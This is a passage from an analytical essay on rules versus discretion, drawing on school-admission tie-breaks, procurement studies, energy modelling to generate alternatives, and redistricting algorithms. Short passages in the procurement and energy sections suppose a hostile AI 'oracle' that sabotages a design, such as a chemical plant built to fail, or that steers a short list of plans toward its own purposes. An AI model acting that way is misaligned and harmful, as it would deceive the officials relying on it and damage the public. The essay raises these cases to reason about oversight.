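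The procedure works in rounds. Each pupil first applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no school rejects anybody. The result is *stable*, meaning that no pupil misses out on a school she prefers while it has a spare place or has admitted somebody it ranks below her.

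Erdil and Ergin (2008), in *What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking?*, identified the flaw. Once the lottery has broken the ties, the procedure treats lottery numbers as if they were real priorities and protects them at the pupils' expense. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, illustrate this with three pupils and three schools that have one place each. With names added, the pupils' wishes are as follows:

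| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Park | Hill | Lake |
| Ben | Hill | Park | Lake |
| Cal | Hill | Park | Lake |

Park ranks Ben first, then Amy, then Cal. Hill has no preference, and the lottery there puts Amy first, then Cal, then Ben.

Amy applies to Park, and Ben and Cal apply to Hill, which keeps Cal because of his lottery number. Ben then applies to Park, which prefers him to Amy. Amy applies to Hill and beats Cal in the lottery. Cal applies to Park, which keeps Ben, so Cal ends up at Lake. Amy is now at Hill and Ben is at Park. If they swapped, both would get their first choice and Cal would be no worse off. The procedure doesn't allow the swap because Cal has a better lottery number at Hill than Ben, even though Hill had no preference between them.

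Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who helped New York redesign its admissions in 2003, later measured how often this happens there. They simulated 250 lotteries using the choices that about 79,000 pupils submitted for 2006–07. In every lottery, some pupils could have had a school they liked better at no other pupil's expense and without violating any school's real priorities. On average there were about 1,500 such pupils, or 1.9%, and more than half of them could have moved up at least two places on their lists.

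In Boston, by the same calculation, an average of only 6.5 of about 2,900 children starting elementary school could have done better. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues think this is mainly because preferences followed a different pattern there, partly due to geography and partly because parents were choosing for younger children. The same tie-break can therefore do almost no harm in one city and keep more than a thousand pupils out of a better school in another.

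Some arbitrary rules are better than others. New York's officials at first wanted to give each pupil a separate lottery number at every school, which they thought was fairer. In the simulations, giving each pupil one number for all schools got about 2,255 more pupils their first choice but left about 190 more without a place. The city adopted the single number after similar tests on its first year of real applications.

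Erdil and Ergin found a fast way to identify all the swaps that pupils like Amy and Ben could make after the lottery, but allowing these swaps would give families a reason to lie. Suppose Amy really prefers Lake to Hill, though Park is still her favourite. If she says so, she ends up at Lake, Ben at Park and Cal at Hill. Cal already has his first choice, so no swap would help Amy without hurting somebody else. If she pretends to prefer Hill to Lake, the procedure sends her to Hill, and she can then swap with Ben and go to Park.

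Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that, whatever tie-break a city uses, no method can do better than deferred acceptance for some pupils and worse for none while still giving every pupil a good reason to list schools honestly. New York cared about honesty because families had to guess which schools were safe to name under the old system. Honest lists also show the city which schools people want. Nobody knows how many of the 1,500 pupils would still gain if families stopped listing schools honestly.

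An oracle that improves on a fixed rule could create the same temptation. If the bakery's AI tried to please the cafés, each café would have a reason to exaggerate how much it minds cold bread, which it doesn't have under alphabetical order.

The New York figure is also a minimum, because it includes only improvements that leave nobody worse off. If a lottery gives the last place at a school to a child who slightly prefers it instead of one who badly needs it, that doesn't count as a loss, since a ranked list doesn't record how strongly anyone feels.

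### The same freedom in different hands

According to the break-even formula, discretion is worth giving only to some decision-makers. Government purchasing is a good place to check this because officials buy similar things under different rules, and researchers can compare what they pay.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who buy ordinary supplies such as paper for government offices. Government accountants must approve their spending. The researchers gave one group of officers more freedom from the accountants, offered another a bonus for good performance, gave a third both, and changed nothing for a fourth. Greater freedom alone cut prices by 9% with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial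 year. Bonuses had little effect except where accountants approved spending more promptly.

The experiment moved authority from the accountants to the officers, and it helped most where the accountants had been using that authority badly. It doesn't show that officers with more freedom would also have done better than a well-run system of approvals.

Hungary had the opposite experience. In 2011, its parliament allowed public bodies to avoid open auctions for contracts with an expected value below 25 million forints, then about $90,000. Below that limit, a buyer could restrict bidding to as few as three invited firms. Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014, excluding construction. After the reform, many more contracts fell just under the limit, and fewer fell just above it. Since buyers estimated the contract values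 themselves, many were evidently adjusting them to avoid an auction.

In a simple comparison at the limit, prices relative to the buyer's own advance estimate were about 9% higher when buyers used discretion, and the winning firms were about 32% less productive. That may be partly because the buyers who went out of their way to avoid auctions were worse buyers to begin with. To isolate the effect of discretion, Szucs used contracts from before the reform, when hardly anyone could avoid an auction, to estimate what the same kinds of buyers would otherwise have done. Depending on the method, discretion itself raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered the winning firms' productivity by 10% to 12%. The price effect is statistically well established, but the 12% productivity figure is much less certain, and productivity is only a rough guide to how well a firm does the job.

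Political favouritism appears to explain part of the result. Buyers were willing to give up considerably more contract value to get discretion when a firm with ties to the governing party was bidding, and such firms won more often under the looser procedure. The published version of the study, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), again finds higher prices, less productive contractors and an advantage for firms with government connections.

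The buyers keenest on discretion also tended to choose less productive firms even when they held open auctions. In the model's terms, buyers who sought discretion were more likely to be hostile than buyers in general. Even so, in the 2017 version, Szucs estimates that the best limit would be about 6 million forints, not zero. A low limit helps because the worst buyers shrink their contracts to get under it and so spend less public money.

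Hungary's alternative to discretion was an auction, which is a much better rule than alphabetical order because it favours firms that can do the work cheaply. The study therefore shows that discretion did worse than a rule that reflects part of what the buyer should want. Discretion would probably have done better against a truly arbitrary rule.

Other countries fall between these two cases. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) examined changes to the limits for Czech construction contracts in 2012 and 2016 and found that restricting discretion lowered final prices. In Italy, *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2025) found a link between negotiated contracts and corruption only where officials had also restricted competition. Corrupt officials favoured contracts of this kind, yet public bodies with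 an official under investigation used them less often. The paper's 2020 version attributes this to a central monitor who limits discretion where theft is most likely, as the break-even formula recommends. It concludes that Italy uses discretion too little, because the potential benefits are high and the increase in corruption is modest.

The Pakistani and Hungarian results also allow a rough break-even estimate. If a good buyer with discretion saves 9% and a bad one wastes 6% to 8%, discretion saves money on average as long as fewer than about 53% to 60% of buyers are bad. The estimate is crude because both figures are averages over honest and dishonest people in very different systems. But it resembles the bell-curve case, where the possible gain and damage are similar in size and the break-even point is close to a half.

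An AI answerer may be far from that point. A corrupt Hungarian buyer could waste at most the value of the contract, and he might go to prison for it. A hostile AI's design may do damage that far exceeds the value of the project, for instance if a chemical plant is built to fail. The chance of hostility is also harder to estimate, because Szucs could check whether a firm's managers had stood for election, but no similar public record shows whose interests an AI serves.

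Buyers are also many different people. If 1% of a government's 1,000 buyers are crooked, it can expect about ten bad contracts at a time. If all 1,000 offices rely on one AI that has a 1% chance of being hostile, there is a 99% chance of no bad contracts and a 1% chance of 1,000 at once. The average is ten in both cases, so the break-even formula treats them as equal. A government that could survive ten bad contracts but not 1,000 should demand a much lower chance of hostility from the AI than from its buyers.

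## What does a single best plan leave out? The evidence from energy planning

The procurement studies record what buyers paid, but not what else they could have bought. Energy planners can see both, because software that finds the cheapest power system for a country can also find others that cost slightly more. Their work shows how much a single answer can leave out, even when a sensible rule picks it.

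An *energy system model* works out what a region should build and how to run it. The unknowns include the amount of wind power at each place, the size of each power line and the output of each plant in each hour. The constraints require supply to meet demand at all times, equipment to stay within its capacity and emissions to stay below a limit. If x stands for all the unknowns, f(x) for the total cost and X for the set of plans that meet the constraints, the software solves

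minimise f(x) over all x in X.

An energy planning model that minimizes cost returns one plan, but a plan that costs only slightly more can be very different. Almost everyone cares about cost, and two plans seldom cost exactly the same, so an arbitrary tie-break is rarely needed.

### Why the minimum is flat

Take an island that gets its electricity only from wind and sun. Developers use the best sites first, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Let w be the percentage that comes from wind and s = 100 − w the percentage from solar. Suppose that wind costs 40w + 0.2w² and solar 48s + 0.2s², both in thousands of pounds a year. Adding the two and simplifying gives

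total cost = 5,360 + 0.4(w − 60)².

The cheapest plan gets 60% of its electricity from wind and costs £5.36 million a year. The extra cost of any other plan grows with the square of the difference between its wind share and 60%, so small changes add little. A plan with 50% or 70% wind costs only £40,000 more a year, or about 0.75%.

| Extra cost allowed | Possible share of wind |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 52% to 68% |
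| 1% | 48% to 72% |
| 2% | 44% to 76% |
| 4% | 37% to 83% |

Quadrupling the allowance only doubles the range, so the first half per cent widens the range more than any later half per cent. Most real models use straight-line costs instead of smooth curves, but the combined costs of many sites of different quality form a curve of much the same shape.

The cheapest mix also depends on forecasts. If solar's starting cost turns out to be 10% lower, at 43.2 instead of 48, the cheapest share of wind drops from 60% to 54%. Yet an island that kept to 60% would pay only about 0.3% more than necessary. As with the two nearly equal clinic sites, the choice depends on a difference that nobody can measure in advance.

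### Finding the other plans

*Modelling to generate alternatives*, or MGA, is a method for finding these near-rivals. It dates from 1979, and energy modellers took it up in 2011. The first step is to solve the original problem and note the lowest cost, f\*. The analyst then decides how much extra cost is acceptable, say 2%, and turns that limit into a new constraint:

f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f\*, with ε = 0.02.

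Cost is now a limit instead of a goal, so the analyst can give the software a different goal. The analyst can ask for as little wind power as possible, then as much as possible, and then do the same for every other technology. On the island, the first two searches would return plans with 44% and 76% wind. An older technique, "hop, skip and jump", penalizes whatever the plans found so far rely on, searches again, and repeats this until the analyst has enough plans.

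The searches for extremes also show which plans between them are acceptable. In a model with linear costs and constraints, a half-and-half blend of two acceptable plans meets every constraint and costs no more than their average. Blends in other proportions are acceptable too, so if one acceptable plan has 44% wind and another has 76%, every share in between is possible. But the technologies can't all be low at once, because a plan with little wind needs a lot of something else.

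### Europe with less wind

In *The near-optimal feasible space of a renewable power system model*, Neumann and Brown (2021) applied the method to the whole European electricity system. Their model divides Europe into 100 regions and a year into 4,380 two-hour steps. They took eight groups of equipment, such as onshore wind turbines, batteries and power lines, and looked for the least and the most of each that a plan could include. They repeated this for every combination of eight cost margins between 0.5% and 10% and three cuts in greenhouse gas emissions (80%, 95% and 100%), which produced 384 plans. Similar searches for individual countries brought the total to 1,968.

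The cheapest fully renewable system costs €246 billion a year. It gets just over half its electricity from offshore wind, about a quarter from onshore wind and 16% from solar panels. Spending a few percent more would add billions of euros a year, but it would allow very different systems. A gigawatt (GW), the unit of capacity in the table, is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

| Extra cost | Per year | What becomes possible |
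|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €1.2 billion | About 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
| 1% | €2.5 billion | A third less solar capacity |
| 4% | €9.8 billion | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | €18.5 billion | No offshore wind |
| 10% | €24.6 billion | No solar panels |

Europe can stay within 10% of the lowest cost with wind farms only on land or only at sea, but it needs one or the other. A minister who saw only the cheapest plan, which has both, might conclude that both are necessary. Even at 10% above the lowest cost, a fully renewable system needs more than 500 GW of wind power, about two thirds of the amount in the cheapest plan. It also needs some hydrogen storage and some new power lines, but it can do without batteries.

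These differences determine whose hills and coastlines get the turbines and affect who has to live beside new power lines. The cheapest fully renewable plan expands the transmission network by 71%, but for 10% more money Europe could manage with a marginal expansion by building more storage and spreading power stations more evenly. If the goal were a 95% cut in emissions, any one country could give up any one generation or storage technology for less than 5% extra cost, because its neighbours could make up for it.

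Neumann and Brown modelled only electricity, with a single set of cost forecasts, and they note that the results might be very different if the model also covered sectors such as heating and transport. But studies of other systems have also found that plans can vary widely at little extra cost. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, compared six studies, including Neumann and Brown's, of individual European countries, the western United States and Europe as a whole. At 2% extra cost, wind capacity could differ from that in the cheapest plan by up to 47%, and solar capacity by up to 68%.

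Lombardi and colleagues calculate those percentages by dividing the change in wind or solar capacity by the cheapest plan's total renewable capacity. Suppose the cheapest plan has 60 GW of wind and 40 GW of solar, and another has only 13 GW of wind. They would report the 47 GW difference as 47% of the 100 GW total, although wind has fallen by 78%. Dividing by the total lets them calculate a change even when the cheapest plan contains none of a technology.

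The two figures are also the largest shifts in the collection, not typical ones. The solar figure is large partly because a gigawatt of solar panels produces less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of wind turbines, so replacing wind with solar takes more gigawatts. The comparison argues for wider use of the method, and it shares at least one author with each of the six studies. Still, the basic finding doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Changing a specification to allow plans that cost up to 2% more than the cheapest one raises the number of valid answers from one to a huge number, and some of them have hardly any equipment in common.

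### Living with the cheapest plan

A wind farm lasts about 25 years and a power line about 40, so a country that builds the cheapest plan will still be using it long after the forecasts behind it are out of date. Lombardi and colleagues argue that this leads to unjustified *lock-in*, meaning that early investments make it hard to change course later. A model might put nearly all the money into wind because its forecast price is slightly lower than solar's, but do the reverse with equally plausible prices. A country that followed the first result would have built turbines and power lines and trained workers for wind, and would find it harder to adopt solar or anything newer. A system with few technologies may also cope badly with surprises such as a jump in fuel prices or a long spell of bad weather.

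This is an argument against relying on one forecast as much as against having one answer. A specification author could test each plan against many forecasts and ask for the one with the best worst case. That would still be a single answer, and probably a more varied system. Lombardi and colleagues accept that such methods are often the better choice when planners know which risks they want to guard against. They recommend MGA mainly for hidden quality, meaning what is hard to put into a model, such as whether local people will accept a wind farm.

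Governments don't usually build the cheapest system. In *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, Trutnevyte (2016) retrospectively modelled Britain's electricity supply from 1990 to 2014. The real system cost 9% to 23% more than the cheapest one would have, depending on the assumptions about technology, prices, demand and interest rates. That gap is at least about as large as the largest margin Neumann and Brown tried.

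Lombardi and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to decision-makers who valued particular features of the system more than saving money. Some of it must come from mistakes, and from forecasts that looked sensible in 1990 but turned out wrong. So the British figures show that the cheapest plan is a poor prediction of what a country will do, but not how much of the extra cost went to things people wanted.

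### What people on one campus wanted

More direct evidence comes from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which uses about as much energy as 12,000 households and aims to stop emitting greenhouse gases by 2045. Researchers there have used MGA to look for ways to heat, cool and power the campus. *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025) describes how the modellers first presented the cheapest plan to the people responsible for the decision, then discussed with them how much extra cost to allow and which features to vary.

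*Modelling to generate alternatives for decarbonizing the energy supply* (Esser, 2024) found that accepting even 1% extra cost left a university with a wide choice of heating equipment. It compared five plans and the interests each might serve. Some used a greater variety of equipment, which takes more work to install and maintain. Others might double as facilities for research and teaching, a benefit to the university that a cost model leaves out. The university had not yet made its decision, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the alternatives changed anyone's mind.

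A later study of the same campus, Bergup, Finke and colleagues' *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), tested how well the cheapest plan matched people's priorities. The researchers first interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and outside experts, about what they wanted from the energy supply. From the answers they drew up 11 measures, including running costs, land use, exposure to price swings and the number of lorries crossing the campus. They then generated 691 plans that cost up to 30% more than the cheapest. In a second round of interviews, they asked how much each measure mattered, and used the answers to rank all the plans separately for each of 11 participants (one a pair who answered jointly).

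The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th on every list, and it was in the top 10% for only three participants. A plan drawn at random from the 691 would rank 346th on average. Choosing the cheapest plan was therefore much better than using an arbitrary tie-break, but dozens of plans fitted each participant's priorities better than the cheapest one.

It is less clear how much better each person's favourite was, because several other plans scored almost as well. A plan ranked 50th may be only slightly worse than the first. The ranks also depend on which plans are on the list, and the researchers deliberately made many of theirs extreme. The rankings came from a formula applied to each person's stated priorities, rather than from anyone reading all 691 plans and picking one.

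The participants also disagreed with one another, and no plan was in everybody's top 10%. One participant cared most about keeping investment low, which favoured boilers that burn biomethane, a gas made from organic waste and similar material. Two others wanted protection from price swings and so did best with plans that used less electricity. Whatever the university builds will suit some of them poorly. But every plan in anybody's top 10% made full use of a deep geothermal plant and of waste heat from the university's data centre, even though the geothermal plant is expensive to build. The university could therefore commit to those two and decide the rest later.

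### The trouble with a longer list

More plans mean more work for the people who have to choose. Bergup and colleagues report that participants in the earlier Bochum project found the large set of alternatives hard to interpret. Decision-makers often ask modellers for simple results, and a single plan is among the simplest. Software can help, for instance with sliders that hide every plan above a chosen amount of onshore wind, but people still have to decide what limits to set.

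Computing time is another obstacle. Neumann and Brown's 384 main searches took an average of 6.5 hours each, and the 1,584 national ones took 3.5 hours each. They would have taken about 11 months if run one after another. The researchers ran searches in parallel, and newer methods are faster, but planners often want to use that computing power for a more detailed model instead.

Planners don't always need hundreds of plans. To test a claim that a country cannot do without nuclear power, they can run the model once more to find the plan that uses the least nuclear power within the cost limit. Lombardi and colleagues recommend at least this much. They also concede that the cheapest plan may be enough when a government only wants a rough idea of the cost and won't use the result to decide what to build.

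A harder problem is that the list depends on the analyst's choices, starting with the margin. Most studies allow 2% to 20% extra cost, a range based largely on Trutnevyte's British figures and some recent trials with stakeholders. On the island, raising the margin from 1% to 4% would double the range of wind shares, so an analyst who wanted wind power to look indispensable could pick a small margin.

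The analyst also has to choose where to search, because the number of possible plans is practically infinite and any list is a small sample. In *What is redundant and what is not?*, Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger (2022) tested four search strategies on a European model with 97 nodes. For a fixed number of plans, strategies that found more variety in technology found less variety in location. A search that concentrated on technology could miss plans that spread wind and solar farms more evenly, which local people may prefer.

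Some searches also produce poor plans. When the goal is to maximise the capacity of a technology, the software may spend the extra money on equipment that never runs, as Bergup and colleagues found in some of their own results. A long list can therefore include bad plans, which makes a short list of good ones tempting.

If an untrusted oracle draws up that short list, it regains much of the discretion that a canonical answer would have removed. It could offer the minister five plans that all suit its own purposes, just as the dispatcher could offer the bakery five schedules that all put his sister's rival last. The specification author can prevent this by fixing the margin and the search directions before the oracle starts. For example, "the least onshore wind possible at 2% extra cost" is a single number, so the oracle has nothing to choose, though somebody must still check that the number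 is right.

### When everyone gets the same plan

If many towns or universities ask the same oracle the same question and each gets the one canonical answer, their plans will all leave out the same good ideas, even when nobody is hostile. The people interviewed at Bochum suggested using waste heat from a nearby sewage works, but the model left it out for lack of data. If every university relied on a model with that gap, none would try the idea, and the data would stay missing.

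*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can make everyone worse off, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces (*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, 2021). In a simple example, two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is outstanding. The algorithm overlooks her 10% of the time. Each firm's own interviewer overlooks her 20% of the time, independently of the algorithm and of the other interviewer. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

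| This firm relies on | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 45% | 54% |
| Its own interviewer | 44% | 48% |

If both use the algorithm, the first firm hires her 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the second firm overlooks her for the same reason as the first, so each firm's chance of hiring her is 45%. If both use interviewers, she goes unhired only when both overlook her, which happens 4% of the time, so each firm's chance is 48%. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but if both choose it for that reason, each has a 45% chance instead of 48%.

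Unlike a job applicant, a design can be used by many towns. Variety therefore has another benefit, because later towns can copy whatever worked. In the bell-curve model, if ten towns built ten plans with independent scores, the best would score 1.54σ above average, and an eleventh town could copy it. If all ten built the canonical plan, the eleventh would learn how only one plan performs.

Letting AI systems choose freely may not bring back much of this variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that a single language model tends to repeat itself on open-ended requests with many reasonable answers, and that different models often give strikingly similar answers. Towns that consulted several AI systems might therefore still end up with much the same plan. If so, requiring a canonical answer removes less variety than a comparison with independent human planners would suggest.

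A fixed rule can also give different towns different answers. Each town could hold a public lottery to decide which technology its plan should use as little of as possible within the cost limit. The oracle would not influence the result, and the towns would build different systems and could learn from one another. But because the lottery ignores residents' preferences, a town happy to live with wind turbines might get a plan that avoids them, while a neighbouring town that hates them gets many.

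## What happened when electoral maps were left to a formula?

Energy planners get a single plan because their software produces one, whereas people have demanded a single answer for electoral maps because they distrust whoever would otherwise choose. Many countries elect legislators from districts, and somebody has to redraw the boundaries as the population shifts. A state has an astronomical number of valid maps, and the choice among them can decide who wins. Drawing a map to favour a party or group is called *gerrymandering*.

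The economist William Vickrey proposed a remedy in a 1961 article, "On the Prevention of Gerrymandering". He doubted that people could agree on what makes a map fair, so he looked for a fair procedure instead, one that would involve no human choice once it had started. But people would still have to choose the procedure, and they might choose one that suited them. Vickrey therefore required that nobody be able to predict the resulting map in any detail when the procedure was chosen. Alphabetical order at the bakery would fail this test, because every café can see where the rule will put it.

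### Seven districts from six straight lines

Smith (2018), in *The shortest splitline algorithm*, describes a mechanical procedure he invented in the early 2000s that uses only a state's shape and where its people live. To draw seven districts, it finds the shortest straight line that divides the population in the ratio 3 to 4, then divides each part the same way. The four-district part splits into 2 and 2, the three-district part into 1 and 2, and each remaining pair into 1 and 1. If two lines tie for shortest, the algorithm takes the one closest to north–south, and if they still tie, the westernmost.

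Take a flat, rectangular state, 350 km from west to east and 200 km from north to south, with people spread evenly across it.

| Piece to divide | Districts on each side | Shortest line | Tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state, 350 × 200 km | 3 and 4 | North–south, 200 km | Yes: it could be 150 km from either end, and the westernmost wins |
| Eastern piece, 200 × 200 km | 2 and 2 | 200 km in either direction | Yes: north–south wins |
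| Each half of that, 100 × 200 km | 1 and 1 | East–west, 100 km | No |
| Western piece, 150 × 200 km | 1 and 2 | East–west, 150 km | Yes, and neither tie-break settles it |
| Rest of the western piece, 150 × 133 km | 1 and 1 | North–south, 133 km | No |

In the fourth row, the line could lie 67 km from the northern edge or 67 km from the southern one. Both lines run east–west and reach equally far west, so the rules allow two maps. The cause is symmetry, as it was for the council with four identical corners, and a third tie-break, such as "northernmost", would leave only one map. Real states are never this regular. According to the Center for Range Voting's *Splitline districtings of all 50 states + DC + PR* (2007), the program that drew splitline maps for every American state can't recognise an exact tie, so tiny rounding errors in its arithmetic determine which line it picks.

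The algorithm ignores counties, towns, rivers and everything else that people have built or named. It may divide a neighbourhood between two districts, and if a line cuts through a house, Smith's rule assigns the house to the western district. The algorithm also ignores minority representation, so it may spread a minority's voters across several districts or pack them into one without anyone having considered the result.

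The Center regards this blindness as protection against gerrymandering. When readers suggested that boundaries should follow census tracts instead of straight lines, it replied that tracts, highways and county lines are human inventions, which gerrymanderers can redefine. It judged the splitline maps at least as good as the official maps of 2007 in about 98% of states. But the Center promotes the method, and its judgement rests partly on the length of the boundaries, which the algorithm was built to keep short. The one exception it allows is Colorado, where most people live close to a north–south line and the official map, drawn by a panel of judges, follows county lines more closely.

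### Several simple rules, several maps

Smith also describes variants proposed by others. Noam Yorav-Raphael's variant picks the line that leaves the people on each side living as close together as possible. Brian Langstraat's allows only north–south and east–west lines. Another permits less even splits, such as 1 and 3, and then chooses the map with the shortest total length of line. Each variant can single out one map, but different variants can give different maps. Smith writes that he can't say which variant is best without a large comparison that nobody has made.

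Even a formula's tie-break rule can decide a seat. Suppose a square state needs two districts and each quarter of the state has 100 voters. The table shows how many in each quarter vote for the Red party.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 70 |
| South | 35 | 40 |

A north–south line and an east–west line through the centre are equally short. The north–south line gives Red 115 of the 200 votes in the west and 110 in the east, so Red wins both seats. The east–west line gives Red 150 votes in the north but only 75 in the south, so each party wins one. Smith's tie-break selects the north–south line, which gives Red the second seat even though the rule doesn't mention parties.

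Vickrey's test was easier to pass in 1961 than it is now. The Center's program drew maps for all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico in less than a day on one PC built around 2005. A legislature could run each variant of the rule, add the votes from the last election and adopt the variant that gave the majority party the most seats. Nobody would have any discretion afterwards, but the legislators would have chosen the rule knowing what it would do. Adopting the rule years before the next census would help only a little, because most places vote much as they did ten years earlier.

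One variant can be manipulated even after the rule is fixed. Roy Minet proposed replacing the straight line with the shortest path along the edges of census blocks, the small areas in which the census counts people. This avoids cutting through houses, but Smith points out that whoever draws the blocks can then influence the districts. The shortest straight line that halves an area 10 km wide and 6 km tall runs north–south and is 6 km long. But if the blocks lie in six rows and, like bricks in a wall, their sides don't line up from one row to the next, a north–south path has to shift sideways five times. If each shift is at least 1 km, that path is at least 11 km long, and the 10 km east–west path between two rows becomes the shortest. Smith doubts that a law about the shape of census blocks could prevent this, because his own example uses only ordinary rectangles.

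### A contest in Ohio

A formula can also score maps that people draw. Levitt and Williams, in *Analysis of Ohio Redistricting Reform Proposals*, describe a plan that the League of Women Voters proposed in Ohio in 1999. The public could submit maps, and a formula based on the length of district boundaries would choose among them.

After the 2010 census, Ohio reformers held a competition with prizes for the legal maps that scored best on a formula they had published. *Redistricting by Formula* (Altman and McDonald, 2018) explains that this formula combined criteria that look neutral with two political goals, fairness between the parties and competitive districts. A map with short, tidy boundaries might therefore have won under the 1999 formula but lost under this one.

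In their summary on Election Law Blog, Altman and McDonald report that the public's maps covered a broader range than the legislature's on matters of legal and policy interest. The legislature had evidently explored only part of what was possible. But the entrants were competing for prizes, and no politician's seat depended on the result, so the contest couldn't show how parties would behave if the winning map became law.

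The fairness score is also open to dispute. One popular measure counts "wasted" votes, meaning votes for losing candidates and those beyond what the winner needed. LSE's *Why redistricting should not be left to a mathematical formula alone* (2017) presents research by the same two political scientists, who see limits to this approach, especially because there is no consensus on which formula measures fairness well.

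### Mexico's algorithm and the parties' replies

Since 1996, Mexico's independent electoral board has used algorithms to draw the 300 districts that elect three fifths of the lower house. For *No Accountability without Transparency and Consistency*, Trelles, Altman and colleagues (2021) obtained internal records of the 2013 and 2017 rounds. In each of the 32 states, a computer first searches for the map with the lowest score, which is the sum of penalties for unequal populations, awkward shapes and other faults. The political parties then propose alternatives, and a committee of experts selects the lowest-scoring map. The parties can try once more to propose a map with a lower score before the committee recommends one to the board.

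In theory, a party can manipulate this process only by withholding a better-scoring map that would cost it seats, just as Christiano's genies could withhold a proof. Parties had the opportunity to do this because the computer's maps were often not the best available. In 2013, the algorithm produced the best-scoring map in only 5 of the 32 states. By 2017, after the committee had changed the algorithm and the formula, it did so in 23.

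The best-scoring map was often not adopted, as happened in 72% of states in 2017. In Nuevo León, the map with the worst score was adopted over the algorithm's, which had the best. The electoral authority had introduced the adopted map after the submission deadline, and no party had proposed it.

Some of these departures followed a new rule in 2017 that let the parties override the score if none of them objected. In Yucatán, the committee recommended the algorithm's map, which scored 1.53, but all nine parties backed a map with a worse score of 1.705, and the board accepted theirs. The committee also accepted worse-scoring maps without unanimous support, 11 times in 2013 and 13 times in 2017, out of 64 selections in each round (two per state).

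The parties defended worse-scoring maps by citing community ties, local geography and violence by drug cartels. In an earlier round, all the parties in Michoacán joined the governor in asking for a map with a much worse score because they thought it represented communities in the state capital more reasonably. The score can miss such qualities, but the records don't explain how the committee weighed them, so an outsider can't tell a sensible exception from a political favour. The public also had no access to the mapping software or the parties' proposals while the maps were being drawn.

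The formula changed from round to round. The 2013 and 2017 rounds used the same census and constitutional provisions, but the 2013 formula had four criteria and the 2017 formula had two. The weights could also change which map won. The board's rules called equal population the most important criterion, yet an earlier formula gave it only 40% of the weight and split the other 60% among three other criteria. Suppose map A has a penalty of 0.1 for population and 0.5 for everything else, map B has 0.3 for each, and the lower total wins. With weights of 40% and 60%, A scores 0.34 and B wins with 0.30. If population counts for 70%, A wins with 0.22.

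In 2004, the committee decided to use population growth to break tied scores, although this criterion appeared in no law. In Mexico City, the tie-break gave an extra district to the borough of Coyoacán instead of Iztapalapa.

*How does redistricting matter?* (Trelles, Altman and colleagues, 2022) found that the parties did not gain much from the many departures from the formula. The researchers recounted the votes from the 2015 and 2018 elections under different maps. With the 2018 votes, the conservative party PAN would have won 52 districts under the algorithm's 2017 maps, 53 under the best-scoring ones and 54 under those the board adopted. The largest change from the old 2004 map was a gain of seven of the 300 seats for the PRI, then the governing party.

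The choice of map could still have changed the result. With the 2015 votes, the PRI would have won 27 more seats if the board had always picked the valid proposal that was best for the party than if the board had always picked the worst. To explain the actual outcome, Trelles and colleagues suggest that the rules left little room for manoeuvre, above all the rule that keeps municipalities whole. Interviews in Yucatán suggest that the parties had modest aims, such as making one district in Mérida more competitive. Rival parties may also have cancelled out one another's gains.

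Seat totals don't show all of the algorithm's effects. In many states, it moved 20% to 40% of the small voting areas that make up the districts, so many people had different fellow constituents even where the balance between parties stayed the same. The researchers aren't complete outsiders, since they had suggested to the board that parties be able to see and answer one another's proposals online.

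### The decisions left to people in Wisconsin

A court case in Wisconsin shows in more detail how people use these programs. In December 2023, the state's supreme court struck down the maps for both houses of the legislature because many districts included detached pieces of land. It invited proposals for new maps and said it would consider their effect on the political parties. *The Promise of Computational Redistricting*, by Amunson, Becker and colleagues, describes how they drew the Wright Map, one of the six that the court received. They were lawyers and consultants for the people who submitted it, so they have an interest in praising the map and the method. Their long account of what the computer could not decide is more convincing than their praise because it runs against that interest.

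Their program started with a valid map, merged two neighbouring districts at random, and redivided the merged area. It repeated this thousands or millions of times and discarded any map that another one beat on every goal. The remaining maps approach what economists call the *Pareto frontier*, where a map can improve on one goal only by getting worse on another. The program therefore produced a collection of maps, and people had to choose among them.

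Before that, the team had to decide how to measure each goal. Wisconsin's constitution requires compact districts, but researchers have proposed dozens of measures of compactness. The Polsby–Popper score is 4π times a district's area divided by the square of its perimeter. The Reock score is the area divided by that of the smallest circle that encloses the district. A circle scores 1 on both, but other shapes can change places:

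| District | Polsby–Popper | Reock |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle three times as long as it is wide | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Nearly round, but with a crinkled border twice as long as a smooth circle's | 0.25 | Close to 1 |

The rectangle is more compact on the first measure and much less compact on the second. A mapmaker must also decide whether to judge a map by its average district or its worst one.

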